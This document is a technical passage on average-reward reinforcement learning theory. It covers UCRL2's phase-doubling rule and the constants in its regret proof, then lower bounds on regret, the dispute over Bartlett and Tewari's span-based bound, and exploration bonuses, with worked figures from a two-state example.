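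A phase can be about as long as the entire run before it, but hardly longer, because no state-action pair with earlier visits can more than double its count during the phase. The information behind the policy also never becomes badly outdated. The confidence widths shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of visits, so the widths at the start of a phase are at most about √2 times those UCRL2 could compute at its end.

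The number of phases up to step T is at most

SA log₂(8T/(SA)), for T ≥ SA.

A single state-action pair can end a phase once after its first visit, and after that only by doubling its count, which can happen at most log₂ n times in n visits. The total over all pairs is largest when the visits are spread evenly, with T/(SA) for each pair. This gives Lattimore and Szepesvari's bound of SA(1 + log₂(T/(SA))) on the number of phases. The bound of Jaksch and colleagues is slightly looser.

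For S = 6, A = 2 and T = 1,000,000, the bound is

12 × log₂(8,000,000/12) = 12 × 19.35 ≈ 232.

So UCRL2 plans at most 232 times in a million steps. A run of a billion steps would add only about 120 more phases.

The doubling rule can keep UCRL2 on an inferior policy for longer than necessary, as in the two-state example. UCRL2 starts a phase with the inferior policy because slow might lead to high with probability 0.18. The phase ends only after UCRL2 has played slow in low another 19,900 times. Since this policy spends half its time in low, the phase lasts about 39,800 steps and earns roughly 4,000 less reward than the optimal policy would. By the end, the width for slow has fallen to 0.113 and its highest plausible probability to about 0.157, below the 0.17 for fast, so UCRL2 goes back to fast. About 6,100 extra visits would have been enough to reverse the choice. Most later algorithms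 of this type still use the doubling rule or a variant of it, although *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Gaujal, 2025) replaces it to shorten such phases.

### Why not replan at every step?

In an MDP, using each new observation immediately to follow whichever policy currently looks best can make regret grow linearly, even in a very simple case. UCB does this in bandits, where it works well.

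Ortner's *Online Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Deterministic Transitions* gives an example with two states and two actions. In either state, "stay" gives a reward of exactly ½, and "go" moves the learner to the other state for a reward of 0. The optimal policy is to always stay, which earns ½ per step.

Suppose a learner replans at every step. Both "stay" actions have an estimated reward of ½, so the one with fewer visits has the wider confidence interval and the higher upper bound. Once the learner has stayed once or twice in one state, staying in the other looks better. It therefore moves, because a single step without reward doesn't affect a long-run average. But it never stays long enough to justify the move. After two more steps, staying in the first state looks better again, and the learner moves back.

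Every third step is then a move that earns nothing, so the average reward is at most ⅔ × ½ = ⅓. Over a million steps, the regret is at least about 167,000. Lattimore and Szepesvari set a version of this result for UCRL2 itself as an exercise. Without phases, UCRL2 can have linear regret on the same MDP.

With the doubling rule, UCRL2 also alternates between the two states, because each in turn has the higher upper bound. But for S = 2 and A = 2, it goes through at most 83 phases in a million steps. If every new phase began with a move, UCRL2 would lose about 42 in total reward from moving.

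Phases of a fixed length would still give linear regret. If the learner moved once every 100 steps, it would lose 5,000 in a million steps and 10,000 in two million. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, give two further reasons against a fixed length. If the phases are shorter than the optimal policy's mixing time, the learner may never discover how good that policy is, and if they are much too long, it wastes time on outdated policies. The right length depends on the unknown MDP, but phases that grow with the data eventually become long enough without the learner having to know that length.

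### The whole algorithm

UCRL2 takes as input the number of states S, the number of actions A and the allowed failure probability δ.

1. Set t = 1 and observe the first state.
2. Start a new phase. Record its starting step, count the earlier visits N(s,a) to every state-action pair, and set all the phase counts v(s,a) to 0.
3. For every pair, compute the estimated mean reward r̂ and the estimated transition probabilities p̂ from all the data so far.
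4. Compute the widths of the confidence sets for rewards and transitions. Together with the estimates, they determine which models are plausible.
5. Run extended value iteration until the largest and smallest increases differ by less than 1/√t. Let π be the policy that chooses the maximising action in each state.
6. In the current state s, check whether v(s,π(s)) has reached N(s,π(s)), or 1 if there were no earlier visits. If so, return to step 2.
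7. Otherwise play π(s), record the reward and the next state, add 1 to v(s,π(s)) and to t, and return to step 6.

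## Why does the regret of UCRL2 grow only with the square root of time?

The main result of Jaksch and colleagues, their Theorem 2, holds for any MDP with finite diameter D and any starting state. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of UCRL2 after T steps is at most

34 × D × S × √(A T log(T/δ)),

for all T > 1 at once.

UCRL2 follows a policy whose average reward in the optimistic model is at least about ρ*, so it can lose reward only if that model is wrong about the states and actions the learner visits. Each visit adds data, so the model's error after n visits is at most of order 1/√n. The sum of 1/√n over N visits is about 2√N, which is where the square root comes from.

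The two-state example helps show how loose the bound is at each step of the proof. In the phase that starts at time step 1,000,000, UCRL2 chooses the action "slow", which loses 0.1 per time step compared with "fast".

### From received rewards to promised rewards

The rewards are random, so the proof first replaces each one with its mean. By Hoeffding's inequality, the total reward falls short of the sum of the means by more than √(⅝ T log(8T/δ)) with probability at most δ/(12T^(5/4)). For T = 1,000,000 steps and δ = 0.05, this threshold is about 3,400.

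The proof next bounds the loss from failed phases, which start with a confidence set that excludes the true MDP. It has no guarantee about the policy in such a phase, so it allows for a loss of 1 at every step. Because of the doubling rule, a phase that starts at step t lasts at most t steps. Failed phases that start within the first T^(1/4) steps therefore lose at most 1 + 2 + 3 + … up to T^(1/4), which is no more than √T. (For a million steps, T^(1/4) is about 31.6 and the sum is 496, while √T is 1,000.) The probability of a failure at step t is at most δ/(15t⁶), and over the later steps these probabilities add up to less than δ/(12T^(5/4)). Except with that small probability, no later phase fails, and all failed phases together lose at most √T.

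In every other phase the true MDP is plausible. Let ρ̃ be the average reward of the chosen policy in the optimistic model. UCRL2 picks the best plausible model up to a tolerance of 1/√t, so ρ̃ ≥ ρ* − 1/√t, and for every state-action pair that the learner visits

ρ* − r ≤ ρ̃ − r + 1/√t,

where r is the pair's true mean reward. This is the step that needs optimism. It replaces the unknown ρ* by a quantity that depends only on the policy UCRL2 is playing, and the learner is collecting data on that policy. Without optimism, the loss could come from a better action that the learner never plays.

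In the example, this step replaces the true regret of 0.1 per step with 0.192, the difference between the optimistic model's average reward of 0.692 and the policy's real average reward of 0.5. The bound is positive even when UCRL2 is playing the right policy. At step 1,000,000, the highest plausible average reward of the fast policy is 0.17/(0.17 + 0.08) = 0.68, and its real average reward is 0.6. If UCRL2 had chosen the fast policy, the bound would be 0.08 per step, although the true regret would be zero.

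### Why optimistic values differ by at most D

When extended value iteration stops, the value of every state is growing by nearly the same amount per update, namely ρ̃. Leaving aside errors of at most 1/√t, this means that for the chosen policy

ρ̃ = r̃(s) + Σ p̃(s′) u(s′) − u(s).

Here u(s) is the value of state s, and r̃ and p̃ are the optimistic mean rewards and transition probabilities. Subtracting the true mean reward r(s) gives

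ρ̃ − r(s) = (r̃(s) − r(s)) + (Σ p̃(s′) u(s′) − u(s)).

The reward error r̃(s) − r(s) is at most twice the reward width, because both rewards lie within one width of the estimate. The rest is the expected change in value over one step of the optimistic model, and its maximum size depends on how far apart the states' values are.

Jaksch and colleagues show that the values of any two states never differ by more than D. After i updates, the value u(y) of a state y is the most reward that a learner could expect in i steps from y if it could choose transitions from the confidence sets. The true MDP is plausible, so the learner could choose the true transitions, travel from y to any other state x in at most D steps on average, and then follow the best plan for x for the remaining steps. It would miss at most D rewards on average, each of at most 1, so u(y) is at least u(x) − D.

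The diameter D of the true MDP bounds the values in the optimistic model, even though that model may differ greatly from the real environment. This is why the regret bound includes D, although UCRL2 never estimates it.

The bound is often loose. In the two-state example, the optimistic values differ by 3.85, while D is 10. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) proves a sharper bound for the true MDP, where the bias of x exceeds that of y by at most ρ* times the expected travel time from y to x. In the example, this limit is 4, which equals the span of the true MDP's bias.

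Only trips towards the state with the highest bias matter for the span. Bartlett and Tewari call the length of the longest of these trips the one-way diameter, which is 6⅔ in the example. They also give a two-state MDP in which the span, the one-way diameter and D differ widely. One state gives a reward of 1 − α and has an action that leads to the other state with probability ε. The other state gives a reward of 1 and cannot be left. With α = ε = 0.01, the span is 1, the one-way diameter is 100 and D is infinite.

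Dai refines the diameter differently, by measuring the reward missed on a trip instead of the number of steps. The resulting "maximum expected hitting cost" is also 6⅔ in the two-state example, because a learner misses no reward while it waits in the high state.

The proof does not directly justify replacing D with the span in the regret bound, because the values it uses are those of the optimistic model. Jaksch and colleagues point out that it is unclear how the span in that model relates to the span in the true one.

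### Model error and luck

Adding the same constant to all values does not change the expected change in value, since probabilities add up to 1. One can therefore shift the values so that they lie between −D/2 and D/2. Call the shifted values w. With p for the true transition probabilities,

Σ p̃(s′) w(s′) − w(s) = Σ (p̃(s′) − p(s′)) w(s′) + (Σ p(s′) w(s′) − w(s)).

The sum with p̃ − p is the model error: how much the optimistic model overestimates the value of the next state. It is at most the L1 distance between p̃ and p times the largest absolute value of w. Both distributions lie within the confidence width d of the estimate, so they are at most 2d apart, and

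model error ≤ 2d × D/2 = d × D.

This inequality produces the largest part of the regret bound, and it is rather crude. For slow in low, the width is 0.16, so the bound on the model error is 1.6 per visit, although no learner can lose more than 1 per step on average. The actual model error is (0.18 − 0.10) × 3.85 ≈ 0.31. The bound is larger by a factor of 2 because the proof must allow for an estimate that errs in the other direction, and by a further factor of 2.6 because it uses D instead of the actual difference of 3.85.

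What remains is Σ p(s′) w(s′) − w(s), the expected change in value over one step of the true MDP. Over a phase, these changes add up to

- the value of the state in which the phase ends minus the value of the state in which it starts, and
- for every step, the expected value of the next state minus the value of the state that actually followed.

The difference between start and end is at most D per phase, and the number of phases grows only logarithmically with T, so the total stays small. If UCRL2 changed its policy at every step, this argument would allow a loss of D per step, so this part of the proof depends on the doubling rule.

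The differences between expected and actual values each have mean zero given everything that happened before, so they form a martingale difference sequence. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences. Since each difference is at most D in size, their sum exceeds D√(5/2 × T log(8T/δ)) with probability at most δ/(12T^(5/4)).

For a given T, the regret bound can fail in three ways: unusually low rewards, a late failure of the confidence sets, or unlucky transitions. Their probabilities add up to at most δ/(4T^(5/4)). The sum of this over all T from 2 onwards is still below δ, so the bound holds for all run lengths at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

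### Adding up the confidence widths

Each visit to a state-action pair contributes at most D times the width of its transition set. Apart from the logarithm, the width depends only on the pair's visit count N at the start of the phase. If the phase adds v visits, its contribution is proportional to v/√N, so the proof needs a bound on the sum of v/√N over all phases. (For a pair with no earlier visits, N counts as 1.)

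If UCRL2 updated the width after every visit, the sum for 1,024 visits would be 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … ≈ 63. But UCRL2 keeps the old width until the phase ends. In the slowest case, every phase doubles the count, and the sum is

1 + 1/√1 + 2/√2 + 4/√4 + … + 512/√512 ≈ 75.8.

Jaksch and colleagues prove that the sum is at most (√2 + 1) times the square root of the total number of visits, a bound of 77.3 here, so outdated widths add little to the regret.

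The proof is by induction, and the constant c = √2 + 1 comes from the equation c² = 2c + 1. Suppose the bound c√N holds after N visits, and the next phase adds v visits. The new sum is at most c√N + v/√N. Its square is

c²N + 2cv + v²/N ≤ c²N + (2c + 1)v = c²(N + v),

so the new sum is at most c√(N + v). The inequality uses v ≤ N, which the doubling rule guarantees. (The proof treats the first visits separately.)

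It remains to add up the square roots of the visit counts over all SA pairs. For a fixed total of T visits, this sum is largest when every pair has T/(SA) of them, and it then equals √(SAT). The total model error is therefore at most

D × √(14 S log(2AT/δ)) × (√2 + 1) √(SAT) ≈ 9.03 × D S √(A T log(2AT/δ)).

The factor D limits how much the optimistic values of different states can differ. One √S comes from the L1 width, which has to allow for 2^S sets of next states. The other √S and the √A arise because the visits may be spread over SA state-action pairs, each of which the learner has to explore. The √T comes from summing widths that shrink with the square root of the visit count. The logarithm comes from requiring all confidence sets to hold at once.

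### Where the proof wastes S and D

The √S from the L1 width makes the bound looser than necessary. The bound on the model error allows for the worst possible assignment of values to next states, in which every state observed more often than expected has value D/2 and every other state has value −D/2. If the values had been fixed before the learner collected its data, the estimated value of the next state would be an average of n independent numbers within a range of D, and Hoeffding's inequality would bound its error without any factor of S. But UCRL2 computes the values from the same data as the transition estimates, and a proof must account for this dependence to remove the factor.

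The factor D is too large because the proof treats every transition as if it could change the value by D. In the two-state example under the optimal policy, the bias of the next state has a variance of 2.04 in the low state and 1.44 in the high state, or 1.68 on average. A bound that uses only the fact that values lie within a range of 10 must allow for a variance of up to 25.

Fruit and colleagues split the regret in the same way but replace both crude steps. They multiply the error in each transition probability by the value of that next state, instead of multiplying the total error by the largest value. To bound the regret from random transitions, they use Freedman's inequality, which depends on the variance of the differences as well as their maximum size. With confidence sets based on Bernstein inequalities, this gives a regret of order √(DΓSAT) up to logarithmic factors, where Γ is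 the largest number of possible next states for any state-action pair.

For S = 6, A = 2, D = 10 and Γ = 3, the factor in front of √T falls from DS√A ≈ 85 to √(DΓSA) ≈ 19, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound with the smaller factor also contains a term of order D²S²A, which grows only logarithmically with T but is the largest term in short runs.

### What the constant 34 means

No learner can have an expected regret above T, because rewards lie between 0 and 1. A regret bound therefore carries information only once it falls below T. For S = 6, A = 2, D = 10 and δ = 0.05, Theorem 2 reaches this point when

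T > 34² × 10² × 6² × 2 × log(T/0.05) = 8,323,200 × log(20T),

which is after about 183 million steps. The separate parts of the proof add up to much less at that step:

| Source of regret | Upper bound | Value at T = 183 million |
|---|---|---|
| Model error in transitions | (√2+1) D S √(14 A T log(2AT/δ)) | 50,200,000 |
| Error in mean rewards | (√2+1) √(14 SAT log(2SAT/δ)) | 2,130,000 |
| Luck in transitions | D √(5/2 × T log(8T/δ)) | 1,050,000 |
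| Tolerance of value iteration | 2(√2+1) √(SAT) | 226,000 |
| Luck in rewards | √(5/8 × T log(8T/δ)) | 52,500 |
| Failed confidence sets | √T | 13,500 |
| Changes of policy | D SA log₂(8T/(SA)) | 3,200 |

The total is about 54 million, less than a third of what the theorem states. Transition errors account for 94% of this total, so learning the rewards contributes little to the regret, at least in this bound.

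The difference between 54 and 183 million comes from combining all the terms into one short formula. Jaksch and colleagues bound the reward error by a second copy of the much larger transition error, which doubles the constant from 9 to 18. They also replace log(2AT/δ) with 2 log(T/δ), which raises the constant to about 25.6. The remaining terms add roughly 8.

| Steps T | Regret per step by Theorem 2 | Regret per step by the separate terms |
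|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 3.99 | 1.17 |
| 100 million | 1.34 | 0.39 |
| 1 billion | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| 10 billion | 0.15 | 0.04 |

The sum of the separate terms falls below T after about 14 million steps instead of 183 million. That is still a long time for an MDP with 12 state-action pairs.

In the two-state example, a learner that always plays slow loses 0.1 per step, and Theorem 2 does not guarantee that UCRL2 does any better until about step 2.3 billion. This figure is a poor guide to how UCRL2 really behaves, because the proof allows for the worst case at nearly every step. The theorem is more useful for showing how fast regret grows and how it depends on S, A and D.

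### How many steps are enough?

Theorem 2 also tells a user how long UCRL2 must run before its average loss is small. According to Corollary 3 of Jaksch and colleagues, with probability at least 1 − δ the regret per step is at most ε for every

T ≥ 4 × 34² × (D²S²A/ε²) × log(34DSA/(δε)).

The corollary follows from dividing the regret bound by T and requiring the result to be below ε, which gives T > α log(T/δ) with α = 34²D²S²A/ε². T appears on both sides, so the proof uses the explicit value T = 2α log(α/δ), which satisfies the inequality because x > 2 log x for every positive x. This value is simple but about twice as large as necessary. For the two-state example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the corollary requires 4.6 billion steps, while solving the inequality numerically gives the 2.3 billion mentioned above.

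For UCRL2, a tenfold improvement in accuracy requires a hundred times as many steps, ignoring the logarithm. The guarantees for E3 and R-Max grow at least as fast as 1/ε³, so the same improvement requires at least a thousand times as many. The corollary covers the average over the whole run, including the early exploration, and gives no separate guarantee for UCRL2's final policy.

### Logarithmic regret when there is a gap

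A bound of order √T allows for MDPs in which two policies are so similar that the learner needs the whole run to tell them apart. If the best policy is clearly better than all others, UCRL2 should make fewer and fewer mistakes, and Theorem 4 confirms that its regret then grows more slowly.

Let L be the number of steps that UCRL2 spends in ε-bad phases, meaning phases with an average regret of more than ε per step. By definition, the total regret of these phases is at least εL. But the proof of Theorem 2 also works for a selection of phases, and it limits their regret to 34DS√(L A log(T/δ)). Both can be true only if

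L ≤ 34² D²S²A log(T/δ) / ε².

The number of steps in ε-bad phases therefore grows only logarithmically with T.

When the proof covers only some of the phases, visits in the omitted phases make later widths smaller, so the widths are no larger than in a run of only L steps. The proof must also bound the effect of chance in the transitions by order D√L instead of D√T, although L is itself random. For this, Jaksch and colleagues replace the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality with a version of Freedman's.

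Inserting the limit on L into the regret bound for the ε-bad phases, and allowing a loss of ε at every other step, gives the first part of Theorem 4. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, the regret is at most

34² D²S²A log(T/δ)/ε + εT.

This holds for every ε, because UCRL2 does not use ε. Choosing ε = 34DS√(A log(T/δ)/T) makes the two terms equal and gives twice the bound of Theorem 2, so improving on Theorem 2 requires further information about the MDP.

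That information is the gap g, the difference between ρ* and the highest average reward of any policy that is not optimal. Set ε = g/2. In a long phase, a suboptimal policy earns close to its long-run average, which is at least g below ρ*. Its average regret then exceeds g/2, so the phase is ε-bad. Any long phase that is not ε-bad must therefore use an optimal policy, and its expected regret is at most D, however long it lasts. The term εT disappears. With δ = 1/(3T), Theorem 4 states that the expected regret is less than

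34² D²S²A log(T)/g + 1 + (an additive term that does not depend on T).

The constant in this statement is too small. Setting ε = g/2 in the proof gives 2 × 34², and setting δ = 1/(3T) makes the factor log(T/δ) about 2 log T, which doubles the constant again. The growth is still logarithmic.

The additive term covers short phases, in which a bad policy can look good because of the state the phase starts in. In the two-state example g is 0.1, so a phase is ε-bad if its average regret exceeds 0.05. A learner that starts in high and plays the slow policy for 30 steps earns 0.583 per step on average, so its average regret is only 0.017 even though the policy is wrong.

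For each policy π, let T_π be the number of steps after which its expected average reward stays within g/2 of its long-run value. For the slow policy in the example, T_π is 50. Now take a state-action pair and let M be the largest T_π of any policy that uses it. Each time this pair ends a phase, its visits in that phase are at least double the number from the last time. After at most 1 + log₂ M such phases, rounded up, the phases are at least M steps long, and the argument about long phases applies. The short ones lose at most M each, so the additive term is

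the sum over all state-action pairs of ⌈1 + log₂ M⌉ × M.

For the two-state example, this is about 1,400. It can be far larger in other MDPs, because M covers every policy that uses the pair, including very slow ones that UCRL2 may never play. The main term depends on the diameter, and therefore only on the fastest policies, but the additive term also depends on the slow ones.

With the corrected constant, the main term of the logarithmic bound in the two-state example is about 37 million × log T. It becomes smaller than the square-root bound of Theorem 2 only after roughly 32 billion steps. At a trillion steps, the logarithmic bound is about 1 billion and the square-root bound is 5.3 billion.

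An algorithm's mistakes can last longer over time even when its total regret is logarithmic. If the number of visits to an inferior action grows like log T, it doubles only when T is squared, for instance between step 10,000 and step 100 million. Under the doubling rule, phases that return to the action therefore become rarer but longer. Boone and Gaujal measure this by the "regret of exploration", the expected regret over a stretch of steps that begins when the learner leaves an optimal policy to explore. They prove that for UCRL2 and other algorithms with the doubling rule, this regret grows linearly with the length of the stretch in a large class of MDPs. With their own stopping rule, it grows logarithmically if every policy visits all states or the learner knows in advance which transitions are possible.

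The factor D²S²A/g in Theorem 4 is also not the best possible. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) determines a constant K for each communicating MDP such that no algorithm with consistently small regret can do better than K log T in the long run. K is the least reward an algorithm can lose while collecting enough data to rule out every alternative MDP that would require a different policy. Computing K is NP-hard in general. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (Boone, 2025) gives an algorithm that achieves K log T in every communicating MDP, up to terms that grow more slowly than log T. Those terms may still exceed K log T for a long time, so the result does not show which algorithm loses less reward in a run of realistic length.

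## How small can the regret of any algorithm be?

Along with the guarantee for UCRL2, Jaksch and colleagues prove a limit that no algorithm can beat. Their Theorem 5 applies whenever S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log_A S and T is at least DSA. For every algorithm there is then an MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D in which the expected regret after T steps, from any starting state, is at least

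0.015 × √(DSAT).

The MDP may depend on the algorithm and on T. It has to depend on the algorithm, because an algorithm that always plays the same action has almost no regret in an MDP where that action is best.

The conditions are mild. The diameter of any MDP with S states and A actions is at least log_A S − 3, because a learner can steer to only about A different states in one step, A² in two steps and so on. The condition on T excludes runs so short that √(DSAT) would be larger than T, the most that any learner can lose.

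### A good action among many copies

The hard MDP consists of two-state pieces much like the earlier example, with states low and high. The reward is 0 in low and 1 in high. Every action in high leads back to low with probability 4/D. In low, one good action leads to high with probability 4/D + ε, and every other action does so with probability 4/D.

Jaksch and colleagues take about S/2 copies of this piece and put the good action in only one of them. Roughly half of the A actions are attempts to get from low to high. The other half connect the low states of all the copies in a tree: they move the learner to a neighbouring copy with certainty and earn nothing. The longest trip leads from high in one copy to high in another. It takes D/4 steps on average to drop to low, a few moves through the tree, and another D/4 steps to climb to high. The condition on D leaves enough room for the moves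 through the tree. (If D is below 12, the proof uses a simpler MDP, in which all states connect directly and one of them has a better-paying action.)

When S = 20, A = 21 and D = 400, there are 10 copies with 10 attempts each, so the good action is one of 100 candidates. An ordinary attempt succeeds with probability 0.01, and the longest trip takes about 202 steps.

### Why the search costs as much as a bandit problem

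Each attempt in low is like pulling a bandit arm that either succeeds or fails. Results from one candidate give no information about the others, and time spent in high gives none about any of them. The learner therefore faces a bandit problem with about SA/4 arms.

*On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) repeats a short argument that regret in ordinary bandits must grow with √(AT). After T pulls, at least one of the A arms has had no more than T/A pulls, so the learner knows its mean only to within about √(A/T). The learner therefore cannot reliably tell an arm with mean ½ from one with mean ½ + √(A/T). If an arm of the second kind exists and the learner misses it, the learner loses √(A/T) per pull, or √(AT) in total. The formal version gives a regret of at least √(AT)/24 for some choice of rewards.

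Two things change in the MDP. Let q = 4/D be the success probability of an ordinary attempt, and N the number of candidates.

- Successes are rare, so their number fluctuates less. After n attempts its standard deviation is about √(nq), while the good action produces nε extra successes on average. The difference starts to show after about q/ε² attempts. Since each candidate gets about T/(2N) attempts, an advantage ε of order √(Nq/T) stays hidden.
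- Each success is worth a whole stay in high. Without the good action, the learner loses about ε/(4q) per step.

Over T steps the loss is therefore of order √(NT/q). A small q makes the good action easier to detect, which multiplies the loss by √q, but it makes each success more valuable, which multiplies the loss by 1/q. The net factor is 1/√q, so the bound contains √D rather than D. Substituting q = 4/D and N ≈ SA/4 gives √(DSAT), up to a constant.

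Jaksch and colleagues set ε = ⅕ √(Nq/T), which is 0.0002 in the example with a million steps. A learner that divides its attempts evenly makes about 5,000 with each candidate. It can expect 50 successes from an ordinary action and 51 from the good one, and each count has a standard deviation of 7.

The advantage has to suit the length of the run, as the following rough figures for a million steps show.

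| Advantage ε | Loss per step without the good action | Loss if the learner never finds it | Attempts per candidate until it starts to show | Steps needed for all 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.005 | 5,000 | 250,000 | 50 million |
| 0.0014 | 0.033 | 33,000 | 5,100 | 1 million |
| 0.01 | 0.167 | 167,000 | 100 | 20,000 |

With ε = 0.01, the learner loses only about 3,300 in reward during a search of 20,000 steps and then knows where the good action is, although a reliable search would take several times as long. With ε = 0.0002, it has no chance of finding the good action but loses little reward by missing it. Regret is largest at a value of ε between these two, where the search takes about as long as the run. Jaksch and colleagues use a smaller ε than this because their inequalities work best when the evidence is weak.

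The lower bound is consistent with the logarithmic regret in Theorem 4. In that theorem the MDP stays fixed while T grows, so the learner eventually finds the best policy. The lower bound uses a different MDP for each T, and the gap between the best and second-best average reward shrinks like 1/√T.

### The proof in numbers

The formal proof first merges all the low states into one, which makes the task easier because the learner can switch freely between copies. The best average reward stays the same, so any regret that is unavoidable in the merged MDP is also unavoidable in the original.

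It then considers the same MDP without a good action. A learner that starts in low spends about half of its million steps there, so it plays each of the 100 candidates about 5,000 times on average. If one candidate is the good action, the observations change slightly, and the learner may play it more often. But each play provides at most ε²/(q log 2) bits of evidence, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or about 0.03 bits over 5,000 plays. An inequality linking this evidence to behaviour shows that the learner can play the good action at most about 100,000 more times than it would have otherwise.

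Each of these 105,000 plays adds at most εD/4 = 0.02 to the expected reward, so together they add at most 2,100. The learner's expected reward is therefore at most about 502,150, while the benchmark Tρ* is 504,950. The regret averaged over all possible positions of the good action is at least 2,800, so the algorithm must lose at least that much for some position.

For general values, the calculation gives a regret above 0.015 × √(D′NT), where D′ = D/4. Since D′N is less than DSA/16, the printed proof supports at most a quarter of the constant in Theorem 5, though the growth rate is unaffected. In the example, the lower bound in Theorem 5 is about 6,150, but even a learner that never finds the good action loses only about 5,000.

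The wording "diameter D" is also slightly too strong, because the construction only ensures a diameter of at most D. *Finite Constant Frontiers and Auditable Regret Certificates for Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this by stating its own explicit lower bound for the class of MDPs with diameter at most D.

### The gap to UCRL2's guarantee

Apart from constants and logarithms, the upper bound DS√(AT) is √(DS) times the lower bound, or about 89 times in the example. In the worst case, every algorithm needs on the order of DSA/x² steps to bring its average regret per step below x. Corollary 3 guarantees this for UCRL2 only after on the order of D²S²A/x² steps, which is DS = 8,000 times as many.

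The two bounds agree on √A and √T, so no algorithm can improve on these. They left open whether the true worst case grows with DS, with √(DS) or with something in between. Jaksch and colleagues conjectured that the lower bound has the right exponents for both S and D. An analogy with bandits supports this. A bandit with B arms has a regret of order √(BT), while an MDP has SA state-action pairs to explore, and a mistake can take D steps to undo. For S, they also pointed to Delayed Q-learning, an algorithm for discounted rewards whose learning time grows in proportion to SA. Zhang and Ji (2019) confirmed the conjecture in *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function*, where they reached √(DSAT) up to logarithmic factors.

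### The dispute over a stronger lower bound

Before that, it was unclear whether the lower bound might be too low. Bartlett and Tewari had an upper bound in which the span of the bias replaces D, and they claimed a lower bound to go with it: for every algorithm there is an MDP in which that algorithm's expected regret is at least a constant times

D_ow × √(SAT),

where D_ow is the one-way diameter. This is often described as a bound linear in the span. Strictly speaking, D_ow is an upper limit on the span, but the two nearly coincide in the MDP that Bartlett and Tewari use. If the claim were true, their upper bound would be optimal except for a factor of √S.

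They modify the two-state piece so that the good action is in the high state. The learner moves from low to high with probability α, and ordinary actions in high lead back to low with the much smaller probability α². The good action lowers that second probability slightly. For α = 0.1, moving up takes 10 steps on average and moving down takes 100, so D_ow = 10 and D = 100, while the span is about 9.1.

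Jaksch and colleagues noted that D_ow equals √D in this example, so D_ow√(SAT) is the same as their own bound, √(DSAT). But this agreement does not make the claim true. If it were true, no algorithm could have regret proportional to the square root of the span.

Bartlett and Tewari only sketched their proof, for lack of space. Osband and Van Roy tried to complete it with the standard techniques but obtained at most √(D_ow SAT), which is weaker than the 2010 result because D_ow never exceeds D. They suspect that the sketch counts the same loss repeatedly. A bad decision in the high state can send the learner to the low state for about D_ow steps, so the learner may lose about D_ow in future reward. The sketch counts this loss at every step until the learner finds the good action, even though the loss counted for the bad decision already includes the steps that follow in the low state.

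The sketch's parameters also do not yield the claimed bound. It sets the advantage of the good action to α²√(SA/T) and assumes that the learner must try each of about SA candidates α²/ε² times. That takes T/α² tries, which for α = 0.1 is a hundred times the length of the run. With such a small advantage, a learner that never finds the good action loses only about α√(SAT), whereas the claimed bound is of order √(SAT)/α. Making the advantage just large enough for the search to fit into the run raises the loss to about √(SAT), but the factor D_ow is still missing.

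Osband and Van Roy recommended treating the claim as a conjecture that is probably false, and conjectured instead that √(DSAT) cannot be improved. Zhang and Ji's upper bound settles the question for long runs, because it grows only with the square root of a known limit on the span.

### Related limits

A lower bound that scales with the square root of the span does hold. An MDP with diameter at most c also has span at most c, so the hard MDPs of Jaksch and colleagues also give a lower bound here. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) states that, among all MDPs with span at most c, the worst-case regret of any algorithm is at least of order √(cSAT).

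Regret bounds usually also contain terms that hardly grow with T but can be large enough to matter in short runs. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (Zamir, Zurek and Chen, 2026) proves that no algorithm can reduce these terms below the order of sp(h)²SA if the learner does not know the span in advance. In the example, the span is about 50, so sp(h)²SA is roughly a million, and √(sp(h)SAT) exceeds it only after about 50 million steps. If the learner knows the span, the additional terms need to grow only in proportion to it.

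The construction also carries over to problems in which the environment resets after every H steps. Darwiche Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2021) give rigorous proofs for this case in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*. The episode length H takes the place of D, and K episodes contain HK steps, so √(DSAT) becomes √(H²SAK). If the transition probabilities may differ from one step of the episode to the next, the bound rises to √(H³SAK). In the hard MDP for this second setting, the learner first waits in a starting state, then passes through a tree and tries an action at one of its leaves. One action at one leaf is slightly better than the rest, but only at one step of the episode. The learner must therefore find the right step as well as the right leaf and action, which increases the number of bandit arms from about SA to about HSA.

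## Can a bonus added to rewards replace the set of models?

Extended value iteration searches a set of transition distributions for every state-action pair at every update. Planning uses only one number from each search, the highest plausible expected value of the next state. If a simple formula gave that number, or an upper bound on it, the learner could plan with its estimated model and add to the reward the difference between the formula's result and the expected next-state value under that model.

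The L1 set has such a formula. A width of d lets a total probability of d/2 move between next states, and each unit of probability gains at most the highest value minus the lowest. So for any values u,

max over plausible p of Σ p(s′) u(s′) ≤ Σ p̂(s′) u(s′) + (d/2) × sp(u),

where sp(u) is the span of the values. The last term is an exploration bonus, an amount added to the estimated reward of a rarely tried action so that its value is overestimated. It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as the visits n increase.

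The bonus explains why UCRL2 wrongly chooses slow in the two-state example at step 1,000,000. The two values differ by 3.85, so the bonus is 0.08 × 3.85 ≈ 0.31 for slow and 0.02 × 3.85 ≈ 0.08 for fast. The estimated model puts fast ahead by 0.05 × 3.85 ≈ 0.19, but the bonus for slow is 0.23 larger, which puts slow ahead overall.

The bonus can equal the gain from the search, but it can also be larger. In the earlier example of three next states with values (10, 6, 0), both add 2 when d = 0.4. When d = 0.8, the search adds 2.8 and the bonus adds 4, because the search can take only 0.2 of probability from the worst state. If every observed transition had led to the best state, the search would add nothing, while a bonus of 2 would raise the expected value to 12, above the highest next-state value of 10. These excesses can build up over repeated updates, so bonus algorithms usually cap their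 values.

Setting a sensible cap requires knowing roughly how large the values can be. In the average-reward setting, the learner does not know the span in advance, so bonus methods such as FOCUS have to control it in some other way. The problem is easier if the environment resets after a fixed number of steps.

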